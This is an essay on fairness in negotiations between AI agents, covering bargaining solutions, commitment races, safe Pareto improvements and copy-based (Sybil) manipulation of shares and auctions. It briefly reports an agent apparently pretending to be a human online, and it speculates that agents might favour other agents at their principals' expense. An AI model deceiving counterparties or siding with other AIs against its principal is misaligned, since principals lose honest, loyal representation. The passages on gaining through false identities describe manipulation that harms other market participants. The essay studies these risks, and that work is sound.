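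The people with weaker agents mostly didn't notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals by Opus 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. They also ranked the results of all the markets without knowing which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group was small, and its members may not have cared much about a few dollars, since Anthropic had given each of them $100 to spend.

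On this view, an unnoticed loss is still a loss to the principal. It may be harder to correct, because people who don't know they got a bad deal won't complain or switch to a better agent. An unnoticed loss also conflicts with Gabriel's requirement that people can know and accept the principles behind institutions that shape their lives. A market could hardly meet that requirement if the main reason for a bad price was a weakness the customer couldn't detect. The models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier, but a newer model's user can lose in the same way if the other side has a better one.

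In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) ask whether such differences are worse than those societies already accept in legal and financial advice. They distinguish three kinds of inequality: whether people can use an agent at all, how good it is, and how many they can run. The third makes the comparison with lawyers less reassuring, because a large company could run thousands of agents at once while a customer has one. People with few alternatives are also likely to depend more on their agents, so a bad agent would harm them more.

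Sharp and colleagues consider universal basic agency a promising proposal. It treats access to a good enough agent as one of Rawls's primary goods, to which everyone is entitled even if others have better agents. This would help with tasks such as claiming a benefit, where success doesn't depend much on how good other people's agents are. It would help less when a buyer and seller are dividing $90, because a better agent gains the buyer little if the seller's agent improves as much. In bargaining, the minimum standard would have to rise with the strongest agents, or the market would need rules that make bargaining skill less important, such as having an arbiter set the price at the midpoint.

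### When it is unclear whom an agent serves

So far, each agent has had one principal with clear wishes. Suppose instead that a couple sends a single agent to book a holiday, with the payoffs of the asymmetric game of Bach or Stravinsky. A city hotel is worth 4 to one partner and 1 to the other, a beach hotel is worth 2 to each, and staying at home is worth nothing to either. The agent can't be fully loyal to both, so it has to decide which choice is fair, and impartial standards give different answers. Waiting until both partners agree doesn't avoid the problem, because the partner who minds staying at home less can hold out longer.

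The view specifies whose interests the agent should count, but not how to weigh them against each other. When the people it represents disagree, the agent can stop and ask them, much as a lawyer can withdraw when clients fall out. Asking is usually right for a couple, who can settle the matter themselves. Two companies that share an agent would do better to agree on a rule beforehand. The hotel's agent also owes something to both partners, so it shouldn't secretly offer one of them a reward for overruling the other.

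A different problem arises when a traveller's agent hires a search agent, which hires a booking agent from a third developer. The booking agent's authority still comes from the traveller, and no agent in the chain can pass on more authority than it received. If the record of who hired whom is lost, the hotel can't tell whose interests it should consider or who will pay if the booking goes wrong. Pattison and colleagues would require agents to identify the principals who authorised them, and their presumption in favour of access covers only properly authenticated agents. The hotel could therefore refuse to deal with a booking agent that can't show it is acting for the traveller.

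If the hotel does deal with an anonymous agent, it is safer to assume that the agent is acting for someone. The agent's money probably belongs to a person, and cheating the agent would cheat that person. Sometimes there may be nobody, for example when a company has closed and its agent keeps trading. Even then, creditors may have a claim to the money. If no one does, the view implies that nothing the hotel does to the agent can be unfair, though the agent can still harm the hotel by making bookings that nobody will pay for.

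But a hotel that knows who the traveller is may be able to guess how much they will pay and charge them more, as happened to buyers whose agents revealed their budgets. An agent could instead prove that someone has authorised it and guaranteed payment, and name that person only if there is a dispute.

The hardest case for the view is an agent that may have claims of its own. During Project Deal, an employee told her agent that it could buy itself a gift for under $5. It chose 19 ping-pong balls, offered $3 and explained that they were for Claude. The seller's agent expressed delight that they were going to "a fellow Claude", and Anthropic now keeps them in its office on Claude's behalf. The view can explain this purchase without giving Claude any claims, since the employee could spend her own money as she liked.

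The agent's words aren't good evidence that it wanted the balls. In another exchange, an agent apologised for a late reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place, and Anthropic suspects that it was playing the part of a person online. But the seller's reply suggests that an agent that cares about other agents might give them better terms at its principal's expense. A seller wouldn't mind this over $3 but might object if the item were a car.

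Some philosophers argue that future AI systems could have claims of justice even without feelings. If agents had such claims, a deal between two of them could have four parties, the two agents and their two principals. An agent's loyalty to its principal would also need a justification, which the use of a tool does not. Unlike a human broker, an agent doesn't choose the work or get paid for it. Its developer and principal would be poor judges of whether it was owed a share of the gains, because any share would come out of theirs.

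## Can agents with different ideas of fairness cooperate without being exploited?

The six views recommend different terms for the same deal, and developers are unlikely to agree on one view before their agents start trading. One agent may divide every gain equally while its partner favours whoever has the greater need. These two will fail to cooperate if cooperation requires a shared standard of fairness, but perhaps they need only a way to handle their disagreement. This is difficult because an agent that never concedes will reach no deal with a partner that sincerely disagrees, but if it always concedes, it encourages partners to adopt whichever idea of fairness benefits them most.

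Baumann notes that cooperation can break down even when all agents know each other's payoffs, because one side may consider Nash's solution fair and the other the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In the earlier case where Agent 2 can use at most 5 of the 10 units of computing time, Nash's solution gives (5, 5) and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives (6.67, 3.33). Each agent could mistake the other's honest proposal for an attempt to exploit it.

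### When trained agents disagree

Stastny and colleagues tested this in 2021 with small learning programs and four repeated games. Two of the games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, have one outcome that anyone would call cooperation. In the Coin Game, an agent gains 1 by taking any coin but loses 2 whenever its partner takes a coin of the agent's colour. The third game is asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky.

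The fourth game is a bargaining version of the Coin Game. Both agents must step on a Cooperation coin together to collect it, while only the agent of the matching colour can collect a Disagreement coin. The agents' total reward is highest if they always collect Cooperation coins, but one of them then gains more than the other. Under a fairness standard based on equality, the poorer agent would sometimes be allowed to take a Disagreement coin.

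Some agents learned with LOLA, a method in which each agent considers how its own changes will affect what its partner learns next. The developer gives these agents no standard of fairness. Others used a form of tit-for-tat, for which the developer supplies a welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by combining the parties' utilities. Each of these agents learns one policy that maximises the welfare function and another that hurts its partner. It follows the first until the partner departs from it, then punishes the partner for a while. Stastny and colleagues used two welfare functions: the agents' total payoff, and that total minus a penalty for differences between the agents' recent gains.

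They then compared self-play, where agents meet the partner they trained with, with cross-play, where agents from separate training runs meet. Cross-play is much closer to a market of agents from different developers. A score of 0 meant complete failure and 1 meant the best possible result by either welfare function, so a pair could score 1 by satisfying just one of them.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, agents typically also cooperated in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. In the two bargaining games, cross-play scores fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and steeply when they had different ones. The LOLA agents also failed, although they had not been given a welfare function. In Bach or Stravinsky, some training runs settled on B and others on S, so agents from different runs repeatedly failed to coordinate. Two developers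 could therefore use the same method, choose no welfare function and still release agents that settle on different outcomes.

The tit-for-tat agents failed for two reasons. In Bach or Stravinsky, they did not classify a partner's different choice as a defection, and they had no other way to react to it. In the bargaining Coin Game, they classified actions that served a different but impartial standard as defections, and punished the partners who took them.

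Stastny and colleagues responded with a *norm-adaptive* agent, which can follow different standards in different circumstances. It works as follows:

1. The developer gives the agent a list of acceptable welfare functions. The agent picks one, at random or in order of preference, and starts to cooperate by that standard.
2. If the partner does something unexpected, the agent checks whether the partner is merely following a different standard. If so, the agent picks again from its list.
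3. If the partner is really defecting, the agent punishes it as before.

In Bach or Stravinsky, two agents that pick B or S at random until they match will fail to match once on average, which is a small loss over a long series of rounds. Agents in this game failed to coordinate only when their lists shared no fairness standard. The table gives the cross-play scores for the bargaining Coin Game.

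| Standards the first agent accepts | Second agent: total only | Second agent: equality only | Second agent: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pair scored 0.12. Adding the missing standard to the second agent's list raised this to 0.69, and adding it to the first agent's list raised it to 0.91. Disagreement can also be harmless. When the first agent valued equality and the second valued the total, they scored 0.92. This is probably because the second agent gains less from Cooperation coins, so if it insists on equality, it takes Disagreement coins and its partner punishes it. If it cares only about the total, it never claims the extra coins its partner would have allowed.

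The experiment supports a middle position, that agents need at least one standard of fairness both can accept, even if their own standards differ. But it relied on favourable conditions. Each agent knew the other's rewards, the developers wrote the lists by hand, and there were only two standards to choose from.

### The price of flexibility

An agent that accepts several standards ends up following the standard of a partner that accepts only one. The next table shows the average payoffs in Bach or Stravinsky, excluding the few rounds agents lose while searching for a match.

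| | Agent 2 accepts B and S | Agent 2 accepts only S |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 accepts B and S** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Agent 1 accepts only B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each developer wants its own agent to be rigid and the other's to be flexible, but if both build rigid agents, both get nothing. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between robust cooperation and exploitability as fundamental and derive a limit on how well agents can avoid it.

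Suppose Agent 1 has a strategy designed for B, Agent 2 has one designed for S, and each strategy would form an equilibrium with a partner that had the same standard. If Agent 1 could average more than 2 against Agent 2's strategy, it would do better by insisting on B than by accepting S, so S would not be an equilibrium. Agent 1 therefore gets at most 2. By the same argument, Agent 2 gets at most 1. The best result for this pair is (2, 1), which they would reach by playing B a third of the time, S a third of the time and mismatching the rest of the time. They cannot get the coin's (3, 1.5), because an agent that allowed its partner more than these limits would reward the partner for rejecting the agent's standard.

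Agents that refuse to be exploited can still cooperate when they disagree about what is fair, but they can't obtain all the possible gains, even if they can communicate perfectly.

### A rule for accepting unfair terms

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a rule for this situation in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). His example has two agents that can read each other's code and play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Over four rounds, the totals are (12, 12) if both always cooperate and (8, 8) if both always defect.

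You think (12, 12) is fair, but your partner sincerely thinks (11, 13) is. If you accept (11, 13), other agents will learn that they can get 13 from you by claiming the same belief. If you refuse everything except (12, 12), you both end with 8. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept an outcome you consider unfair only if it gives the other side less than your fair outcome would have. You can therefore accept (10, 11), because your partner gets 11 instead of the 12 you consider fair. Your partner can accept it by the same rule, because you get 10 instead of the 11 it considers fair.

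An agent could prepare a series of such terms, each worse for both sides than the one before. Yudkowsky's example begins with the fair outcome (100, 100) and continues with (98, 99) and (96, 98). If the partner has its own series, the two should meet somewhere in between, unless one has a very skewed idea of fairness. The penalty must account for the partner's other opportunities. A seller that responds to a low price by selling only half the goods imposes no penalty if the buyer can get the other half elsewhere on the same terms. This could make the rule ineffective in a market where agents change partners quickly.

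The rule does not determine which outcome is fair. Yudkowsky assumed that each agent has some way of finding a fair outcome, and acknowledged that utilities have no common scale. There are also less wasteful compromises than the one the rule picks. Stuart Armstrong replied that each side could receive what the *other* side considers fair for it. You would get 11 and your partner 12, which is better for both of you than (10, 11). In Bach or Stravinsky, Armstrong's proposal gives (2, 1), the same limit that Stastny and colleagues later derived.

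But Armstrong's proposal gives agents no reason to moderate their claims, because an agent's claim affects only its partner's payoff. An agent could demand much more for itself, either out of spite or to extract concessions in return for withdrawing the demand. Yudkowsky's version lowers an agent's own payoff whenever it exaggerates its claim. The penalty can be small if agents trust each other, and should be larger if they don't.

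### Refusing at random

*Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a later form of the rule, which replaces the series of worse terms with a chance of rejection. Suppose one agent proposes a division of 10 units of computing time, and the other can only accept it or reject it, leaving both with nothing. The responder thinks 5 each is fair. If the proposer demands x for itself, where x is more than 5, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/x. The proposer then gets just under x × 5/x = 5 units on average, so it gains nothing by demanding more.

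| Proposer's demand | Chance of acceptance (just under) | Proposer's average (just under) | Responder's average | Average loss to both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Certain | 5 exactly | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 83.3% | 5 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| 7 | 71.4% | 5 | 2.14 | 2.86 |
| 8 | 62.5% | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 9 | 55.6% | 5 | 0.56 | 4.44 |

A responder that rejected every demand above 5 would also deter unfair demands, but it would get nothing when it met one. With the randomised rule, it still accepts a demand of 8 nearly five times out of eight. The rule also avoids comparing the agents' utilities, because it depends only on the ratio between what the proposer demands and what the responder thinks the proposer should have. Changing the units of the proposer's utility doesn't change that ratio. The responder still has to know the proposer's utilities, though. Armstrong had already proved that no bargaining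 solution can both avoid waste and remove every incentive to misreport utilities, so Yudkowsky designed his rule to waste as little as possible while keeping the incentives right.

This protection also harms sincere agents. Suppose the proposer did slightly more of the work and honestly believes it deserves 6 units. The responder still rejects its demand at least one time in six, and each rejection destroys all 10 units. The responder can't make an exception for honest proposers, because dishonest ones would then imitate them. The losses are smaller when the two agents' standards of fairness are closer. For example, the responder would reject a demand for 5.1 units only about 2% of the time.

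People reject low offers more often than the rule requires. Yudkowsky reports results in which people accepted $4 out of $10 in 79% of cases but $3 in only 45%, so a proposer averaged $4.74 by keeping $6 and only $3.15 by keeping $7. He suggests that harsh refusals may make sense where some people are pushovers. Suppose most responders have a 70% chance of accepting a demand for $7, which gives the proposer $4.90 on average, while pushovers have a 90% chance, which gives $6.30. If more than one responder in 14 is a pushover, a proposer that can't tell them apart does better by demanding $7 than by asking for $5. One developer's lenient agents could therefore expose other developers' agents to unfair demands.

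The random refusal also has to be believable. Once the responder has been offered 4, it would always be better off accepting, so its partner may doubt that the responder will let chance decide. The essay *Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who tried the method on a manager. He announced that if he got an average performance rating, he would stay with a probability of 90%. He got one, rolled a ten-sided die in private and stayed. He had offered to fix the random number in advance with a cryptographic code so that the manager could check it later, but the manager had to take his word. Software agents could use such codes routinely.

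The rule is harder to apply to ordinary haggling, where a refusal leads to another offer. Samin (2024), in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, recommends the randomised rule for threats and commitments as well as for offers, and this difficulty comes up in the discussion that follows. A proposer could demand 9 first and settle for 5 if refused. If the first demand succeeds half the time, the proposer averages 7. The responder could treat its first refusal as final, but it would miss good deals with partners that have learned something new and honestly want to improve their offer. Samin suggests haggling until the partner reaches its best offer and randomising only then, but an agent can't always tell which offer is the last.

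### Garrabrant's fair sets

The examples so far involve one or two numbers, but real agreements have many parts. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) generalised Yudkowsky's idea to any finite number of agents and actions. Each agent has a *fair set* of all the outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. The procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto-optimal among those in every agent's fair set.

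If agents could define fairness however they liked, there might be no outcome that all of them consider fair. Garrabrant therefore requires that each agent always has some response it would consider fair to itself, whatever the other agents do, and that these responses vary smoothly enough with the others' behaviour. A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that at least one outcome is fair by every agent's standard. These requirements exclude an agent that regards every outcome as exploitation unless its partner gives in.

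In one example, cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 2, so full cooperation pays 1 each. Each agent thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and its partner 0.8. Each also insists that its partner must lose 0.1 for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of 1.1. If both end with u, then

u = 0.8 − 0.1(1.1 − u),

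so u is about 0.77. Without the penalty, each would get 0.8, as in Armstrong's proposal. Making exaggeration costly therefore takes only 0.03 from each agent, while the disagreement itself takes 0.2.

In another example, the first agent objects only to getting less than its partner, and the second considers any outcome fair as long as it cooperates itself. Both fair sets include every outcome in which the second agent cooperates, even the one where the first always defects. These outcomes are all Pareto-optimal within the overlap, so the procedure has no basis for choosing between them. The procedure protects agents only from outcomes they object to, so a developer that gives an agent undemanding standards leaves its principal open to exploitation.

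### Bargaining over the standard

Agents could bargain over which standard to use instead of compromising on the outcome. In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (1986), the economist van Damme studied a game in which each party proposes a bargaining solution. If their resulting demands are incompatible, the procedure removes every agreement that gives a party more than it just demanded, then applies both solutions again to the remaining agreements.

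In the computing example, suppose that Agent 1 proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and Agent 2 proposes Nash's. Agent 1 demands 6.67 and Agent 2 demands 5, which is too much in total. The procedure then removes all agreements that give Agent 1 more than 6.67. Nash's solution is still (5, 5), but the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on the most each agent could get, so it moves to (5.71, 4.29). It moves to (5.33, 4.67) in the next round and keeps approaching (5, 5), so Agent 1 gains nothing by proposing the solution that seemed to favour it. Van Damme proved that proposing Nash's solution is the only choice that is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem.

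Whether self-interested parties with rival standards would converge on Nash's solution depends on the procedure they use. This one works by removing agreements, which favours Nash's solution because it satisfies contraction independence. Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected that axiom, so they would have good reason to reject the procedure too. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies a related mechanism so that the egalitarian solution is the only equilibrium. *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems* (Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn, 2004) analyses a procedure in which parties make claims and may then revise them. It leads to Nash's solution without revisions and to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution with unlimited revisions.

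Van Damme's result also requires parties to propose solutions that are Pareto-optimal, symmetric and scale invariant, and that benefit a party whose opponent becomes more averse to risk. Neither of the standards that Stastny and colleagues tested would qualify, because both depend on the units of utility. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) removed this restriction and extended the result to any number of parties. However, an equilibrium among proposals still assumes that parties choose standards for what they can gain from them. If an agent's principal sincerely believes in equal gains, the prospect of a larger gain gives the agent no reason to change its view of fairness.

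### Commitments made before bargaining begins

All these methods can fail if one side commits first. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* illustrates this with Adam, who proposes a division of $100, and Becky, who can accept or refuse. Becky could promise a friend $10,000 if she accepts less than $99.99. Adam would then have to offer her $99.99 to get anything. But Adam could make a similar promise before she does, so they are in a commitment race, where each has reason to hurry. An agent that waits to learn what its partner considers fair may find that the partner has already made a demand it cannot withdraw.

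Samin proposes treating a committed partner like any other. A responder that thinks 5 is fair should accept a demand for 6 with a probability just under 5/6, whether or not the proposer can still change its mind, because then nobody profits by committing. In Samin's version of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver gets 5 if only the other swerves, loses 100 in a crash, and could get a fair 2 by agreeing to toss a coin. If one driver swerves 97% of the time, another who refuses to swerve gets less than 2 on average. However, the other 3% of these encounters end in a crash, which is a serious risk if the payoffs stand for something like a military confrontation.

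One critic in the discussion of Samin's essay objects that the two sides are in the same position. The target wants a policy that makes threats unprofitable, and the threatener wants one that makes resistance unprofitable, whatever the other side does. Each wants its own policy to be the fixed one that the other has to adapt to, and the randomised rule assumes that the target's already is. The objection seems right, because the rule gives a partner a reason to be fair only if the partner knows about it in time and believes it.

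*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) starts from this contest. Two AI agents interact in two phases. In the first, each can commit to how it will bargain, learn about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking or developing new abilities. This phase ends when each knows which single program the other will use to bargain. In the second phase, the programs make their demands and specify what each agent will do if talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. Otherwise, each takes its outside option, which may be to fight.

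The programs may contain conditional commitments. A program might demand everything if it can prove that its partner would give in, and at least half otherwise. Agents may also commit in stages, for example by handing later decisions to a successor with certain fixed principles. An agent may also choose not to learn what its partner has committed to, so that the partner can't influence it by committing first. This is risky because both agents may do it.

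Most of the theory described so far is about equilibria, so it assumes that each side correctly predicts what the other will do. The 2026 model drops this assumption because agents commit before they know each other's programs, and nothing ensures that their predictions are correct. In the table of rigid and flexible agents, suppose Agent 1 thinks there is a probability s that Agent 2 will accept only S. Agent 1 then expects to get 4(1 − s) by being rigid and 3(1 − s) + 2s by being flexible, so rigidity is better if s is below one third. The same threshold applies to Agent 2. If each thinks there is only a 20% chance that the other is rigid, both will choose to be rigid and both will get nothing. Each chose reasonably given its beliefs, but agents without a shared community lack the shared experience that would have corrected those beliefs.

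The model simplifies by assuming that every commitment is fully credible, that agents have no private information, and that reputation plays no part. Commitments also need not fail completely when they clash. In a reply to the model, a reader imagines two agents that each claim 51 of 100 units. Each destroys any of the other's share above 49, plus another half unit of that share for every unit by which its own falls short of 51. Both end with 47, so a small disagreement makes them lose 6 units in total instead of all 100. Baumann likewise recommends proportionate punishment and partial cooperation when agents can't agree on what is fair.

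### Making failure less costly

Agents that can't be sure of agreeing can still limit the damage when they don't. In 2022, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced a way to do this, called a safe Pareto improvement. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, describes it as a change to how agents bargain that makes all of them better off whatever their original strategies were.

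One example is simulated conflict. Suppose that two agents bargain over 10 units of computing time, and that if they fail, each attacks the other's services, which costs each of them 4. Agent 1 is the tougher bargainer. Four times out of five they settle on (7, 3), and otherwise they fight. Their averages are

Agent 1: 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 4 = 4.8

Agent 2: 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 4 = 1.6.

They now agree to bargain exactly as before, but if talks fail, they will simulate the attacks and accept the result instead of carrying them out. If neither wins any computing time in the simulation, both get 0 instead of −4. Their averages rise to 5.6 and 2.4. Even if they had settled more often or on different terms, the change would have left neither worse off, and it would have helped both as long as talks had some chance of failing. They didn't have to agree on which terms were fair or predict how often talks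 would fail.

Simply banning attacks would not be safe in this sense, because the agents might then bargain differently. If Agent 1 gets 7 units only because it is ready to fight, a ban might return the division to (5, 5). If one negotiation in five still failed, Agent 1 would then average 4 units instead of 4.8, so it would oppose the ban.

This also shows why safe Pareto improvements don't determine who gets what. They keep each agent's demands the same and reduce the harm when those demands clash. If the original division rewarded threats, the improved arrangement rewards them just as much. In the example, Agent 2 gains 0.8 but still gets less than half as much as Agent 1. A contractualist who thinks Agent 2 could reasonably reject the original terms should say the same about the new ones, while welcoming that nobody's services go down.

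The arrangement depends on the promise to bargain exactly as before, which Agent 1 may be tempted to break by pressing harder once failure does no harm. If half of the negotiations then failed, the average payoffs would be 3.5 and 1.5, and both agents would be worse off than when they really fought. Each agent therefore needs evidence that the other's bargaining program hasn't changed.

A second example, the surrogate goal, needs less cooperation from the other side. A developer builds its next agent to care about something harmless, such as keeping a meaningless file, slightly more than about what its predecessor valued. An attacker then does slightly better by threatening the file than by threatening the developer's services. The new agent should concede as much as the old one would have, but if it refuses and the attacker carries out the threat, the developer loses only the file. Making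 an agent treat a worthless file this way would take unusually precise training, and the attacker has to believe the training worked.

Agents may also disagree about which improvement to adopt. If one arrangement saved Agent 1 more and another saved Agent 2 more, they would face a new bargaining problem over the savings. The stakes would be lower, though, because either arrangement would leave both agents better off than the old one.

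### Evidence that would settle the question

The limit that Stastny and colleagues derived means that agents that insist on different standards of fairness and refuse to be exploited can't do as well as agents that agree on a standard. Whether they could do nearly as well is an empirical question, and the answer depends above all on how far apart real agents' standards are. If one developer's agent would call 5 fair and another's would call 5.1 fair, random refusals would lose them about 2% of the gains, and negotiating a shared standard would hardly be worth the trouble. If the two figures were 5 and 8, they would lose over a third.

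Researchers could measure how much agents' ideas of fairness differ by asking agents from different developers what each party should get in the same cases. The cases would have to be asymmetric, since impartial standards lead to the same division in symmetric ones. Language models trained on similar human writing might all propose an equal split of money in a symmetric case but propose very different splits when one party needs the money more or did more of the work.

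A second experiment would compare agents that share a standard of fairness, agents with different standards and no way to handle the difference, and agents with different standards and a method for handling it, such as Yudkowsky's rule or a list of acceptable welfare functions. It should also include agents that misstate their standards whenever doing so benefits them. A method would succeed if honest agents did almost as well as agents with a shared standard and dishonest agents gained nothing by misstating theirs. CoopEval's games cannot test this because most have only one outcome that counts as cooperation.

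The agents in such an experiment should also have to estimate each other's payoffs. Stastny and colleagues point out that parties can disagree about facts as well as welfare functions. A hotel's agent and a traveller's agent might both want to split the gain equally but disagree about whether the room would otherwise have stayed empty. A list of standards doesn't help with a factual disagreement like this, and an agent that mistakes it for greed will refuse deals it should accept. Stastny and colleagues also suggest training agents to deliberate together about the principles behind different bargaining solutions. Agents with different standards could then agree on a shared one, provided they didn't simply defer to the more stubborn side.

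The most informative experiment would run for many rounds and let developers revise their agents after each, since a flexible agent may do well in a laboratory where nobody has had time to exploit it. If developers of rigid agents earned more over time, others would copy them until the rigid agents mostly met one another and got nothing. If Yudkowsky's rule works as he intended, insisting on more than others consider fair would stop being an advantage well before rigid agents became that common.

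## Which ideas of fairness fail for agents that can be copied, reset and designed?

Dividing something equally requires knowing how many parties are sharing it. Among people this is usually obvious, because each person has one body and one continuous life. Most ideas of fairness take this for granted, along with the fact that nobody designed people's needs and wishes for the occasion. But an operator can run a software agent as a hundred copies or restore it to last week's state, and a developer can train it to want something else. Some ideas of fairness apply to such agents unchanged, some need revision, and some make sense only for the people the agents represent.

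### How many parties are there?

Suppose agents A and B, which work for different companies, divide 12 units of computing time equally, so each gets 6. A's operator then runs A as three copies, and each copy claims an equal share. The four agents now get 3 units each, so A's company has 9, although it has done nothing to earn the extra 3.

In *Irreducible Governance Structure for Autonomous Agent Systems*, Fernandez (2026) states the general result that if each of N agents gets the same share, a principal that controls m of them gets m/N of the total, which approaches everything as it adds copies. Fernandez also states that no rule that ignores who controls the agents can guarantee equal shares to principals with different numbers of agents. The paper is a single-author preprint, but proving these results takes little more than arithmetic.

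The envy test doesn't reveal the problem. With 3 units each, none of the four agents would rather have another's share, yet B's company would obviously rather have the 9 units that A's company holds. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) proves that the same gap can arise in a more elaborate market. ("Sybil" is the usual term for a false identity.)

Account statistics can make holdings look more or less equal than they are. Suppose two companies hold 5 and 15 units, and the richer one splits its holding evenly among three accounts. A platform then sees four equal accounts. *Inequality in the Age of Pseudonymity* (Yaish, Chemaya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the reverse, in which two parties hold 10 each and one splits its holding into 9 and 1. The Gini coefficient, a common measure that is 0 under perfect equality, rises from 0 to 0.3, though neither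 party has become richer or poorer. The paper also proves that no measure immune to false identities can satisfy the transfer principle, which requires measured inequality to fall when a richer party gives some of its wealth to a poorer one and remains at least as rich. A platform therefore can't use account data alone to show that its market is fair.

Merging causes the opposite problem. If three agents from three companies divide the 12 units by Nash's solution, each gets 4. If two of them first combine into a single agent, that agent and the third agent each get 6, so the merged pair gets 6 units instead of 8. The economist John Harsanyi pointed out this result, known as the joint-bargaining paradox. It is surprising because people normally join forces to bargain from a stronger position.

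One explanation is that the merged agents give up a turn to propose. Suppose a randomly chosen party proposes a division in each round, and the division takes effect only if everyone agrees. Each party's expected share then equals its chance of being the proposer, which is a third for each party before the merger and a half afterwards. Vidal-Puga, in *The Harsanyi paradox and the 'right to talk' in bargaining among coalitions*, analyses a model in which players keep their own turns after joining a coalition, and finds that the paradox disappears in an example from earlier research. If the merged agent in the computing case kept both turns, it would make two thirds of the proposals and could expect 8 units.

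On its own, this repair lets A gain from copying again, because A could run as three copies, merge them and claim three turns. The number of turns has to depend on the number of principals. A's three copies serve one company, so they share one turn, while a merged agent that serves two companies gets two. Fernandez proposes a quota of this kind, which gives each principal the same maximum however many agents it runs.

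Permissions need the same treatment as shares. In *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, Zhu and Wang (2026) warn that if every accepted successor of an agent gets a fresh copy of the original's permissions, the agent's total budget and weight in approvals multiply. An auction that starts from equal budgets, or a vote on which contract to adopt, would then favour whoever made the most copies.

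### Auctions that resist false names

A designer who can't find out who controls the agents can look for rules under which extra identities bring no advantage. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, call an auction false-name-proof if every bidder does best by bidding truthfully under one name.

The standard auction for several goods fails this test. It extends the second-price auction by charging each winner the amount by which its presence reduces the other bidders' total value. Suppose that Agent 1 values each of two servers at 7, and both at 14. Agent 2 values the pair at 12 and a single server at nothing. Agent 1 wins both and pays 12. If Agent 1 instead registers under two names and bids 7 for one server under each name, both names still win. If one name were absent, the other bidders would get a value of 12. With that name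 present, they get 7, so each name pays 5. Agent 1 pays 10 in total and saves 2 at the seller's expense.

Bidding under false names can also let an agent win goods that another agent values more. If Agent 1 valued each server at only 5, Agent 2 should win, because it values the pair at 12 and Agent 1 values it at 10. But if Agent 1 bids 12 under each of its two names, it wins both servers and pays 12 − 12 = 0 for each.

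Yokoo and colleagues prove that no false-name-proof auction for combinations of goods can always give the goods to the agents that value them most. The proof works by assuming that such an auction exists:

1. Two agents each want a different server at 7, and Agent 2 wants the pair at 12. Either of the two would still win if it valued its server at just over 5, so the auction can't charge it much more than 5. Otherwise it would do better to understate its value.
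2. A single agent that values each server at 7 can pose as those two agents. The auction therefore can't charge it much more than 10 for both.
3. An agent that values each server at 5.5 should lose to Agent 2. But it could claim to value each at 7, win both, and pay about 10 for goods worth 11 to it.

Truthful bidding is then not the best strategy in the last case, which contradicts the assumption.

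The simplest safe rule is to sell both servers as one lot, at the second-highest bid for the pair, so that an agent gains nothing by bidding under an extra name. But if two agents want one server each at 7, the lot still goes to Agent 2, who values the pair at 12, when selling the servers separately would produce a value of 14. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (2000), by the same three researchers, describes a false-name-proof auction that did better than the single-lot sale in simulations, though it doesn't guarantee the best allocation either.

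Some sales avoid this problem. Yokoo and colleagues show that the standard auction is already false-name-proof if a bidder never adds more to the total value when more other bidders are present. This condition holds for identical units, such as interchangeable hours of computing time, when each extra unit is worth no more to a buyer than the one before. It can fail for goods that a buyer needs together, such as a flight and a hotel room.

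A platform could instead require proof of identity. Existing schemes use biometric data or a network of acquaintances to confirm that an account belongs to a unique human being. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that neither method works for AI agents, which have no bodies and cost almost nothing to duplicate, and suggests deposits or statements from operators instead. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* also concludes that the first defence is to make identities costly. In the computing example, a second copy raises A's total from 6 to 8 and a third raises it to 9, so a fee of more than 2 units per extra copy would remove the gain. But the fee would also burden a company that needs several agents for separate jobs, and a refundable deposit costs a rich company very little. Identifying the principals is a better solution wherever a platform can do it.

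### Preferences that a developer can choose

Bargaining theory assumes that preferences are fixed before the bargain. This is roughly true of people, who can't decide overnight to stop minding risk. But a developer can set how risk-averse its agent is, and may do so with the bargain in mind.

Suppose two agents divide a sum of 1 by Nash's solution. A *cautious* agent's utility is the square root of its share, and a *bold* agent's utility is the share itself. A cautious agent paired with a bold one gets 1/3, just as the small inn got $30 of the $90 from its holiday package. The table gives the shares for every pairing.

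| | Agent 2 is cautious | Agent 2 is bold |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 is cautious** | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| **Agent 1 is bold** | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

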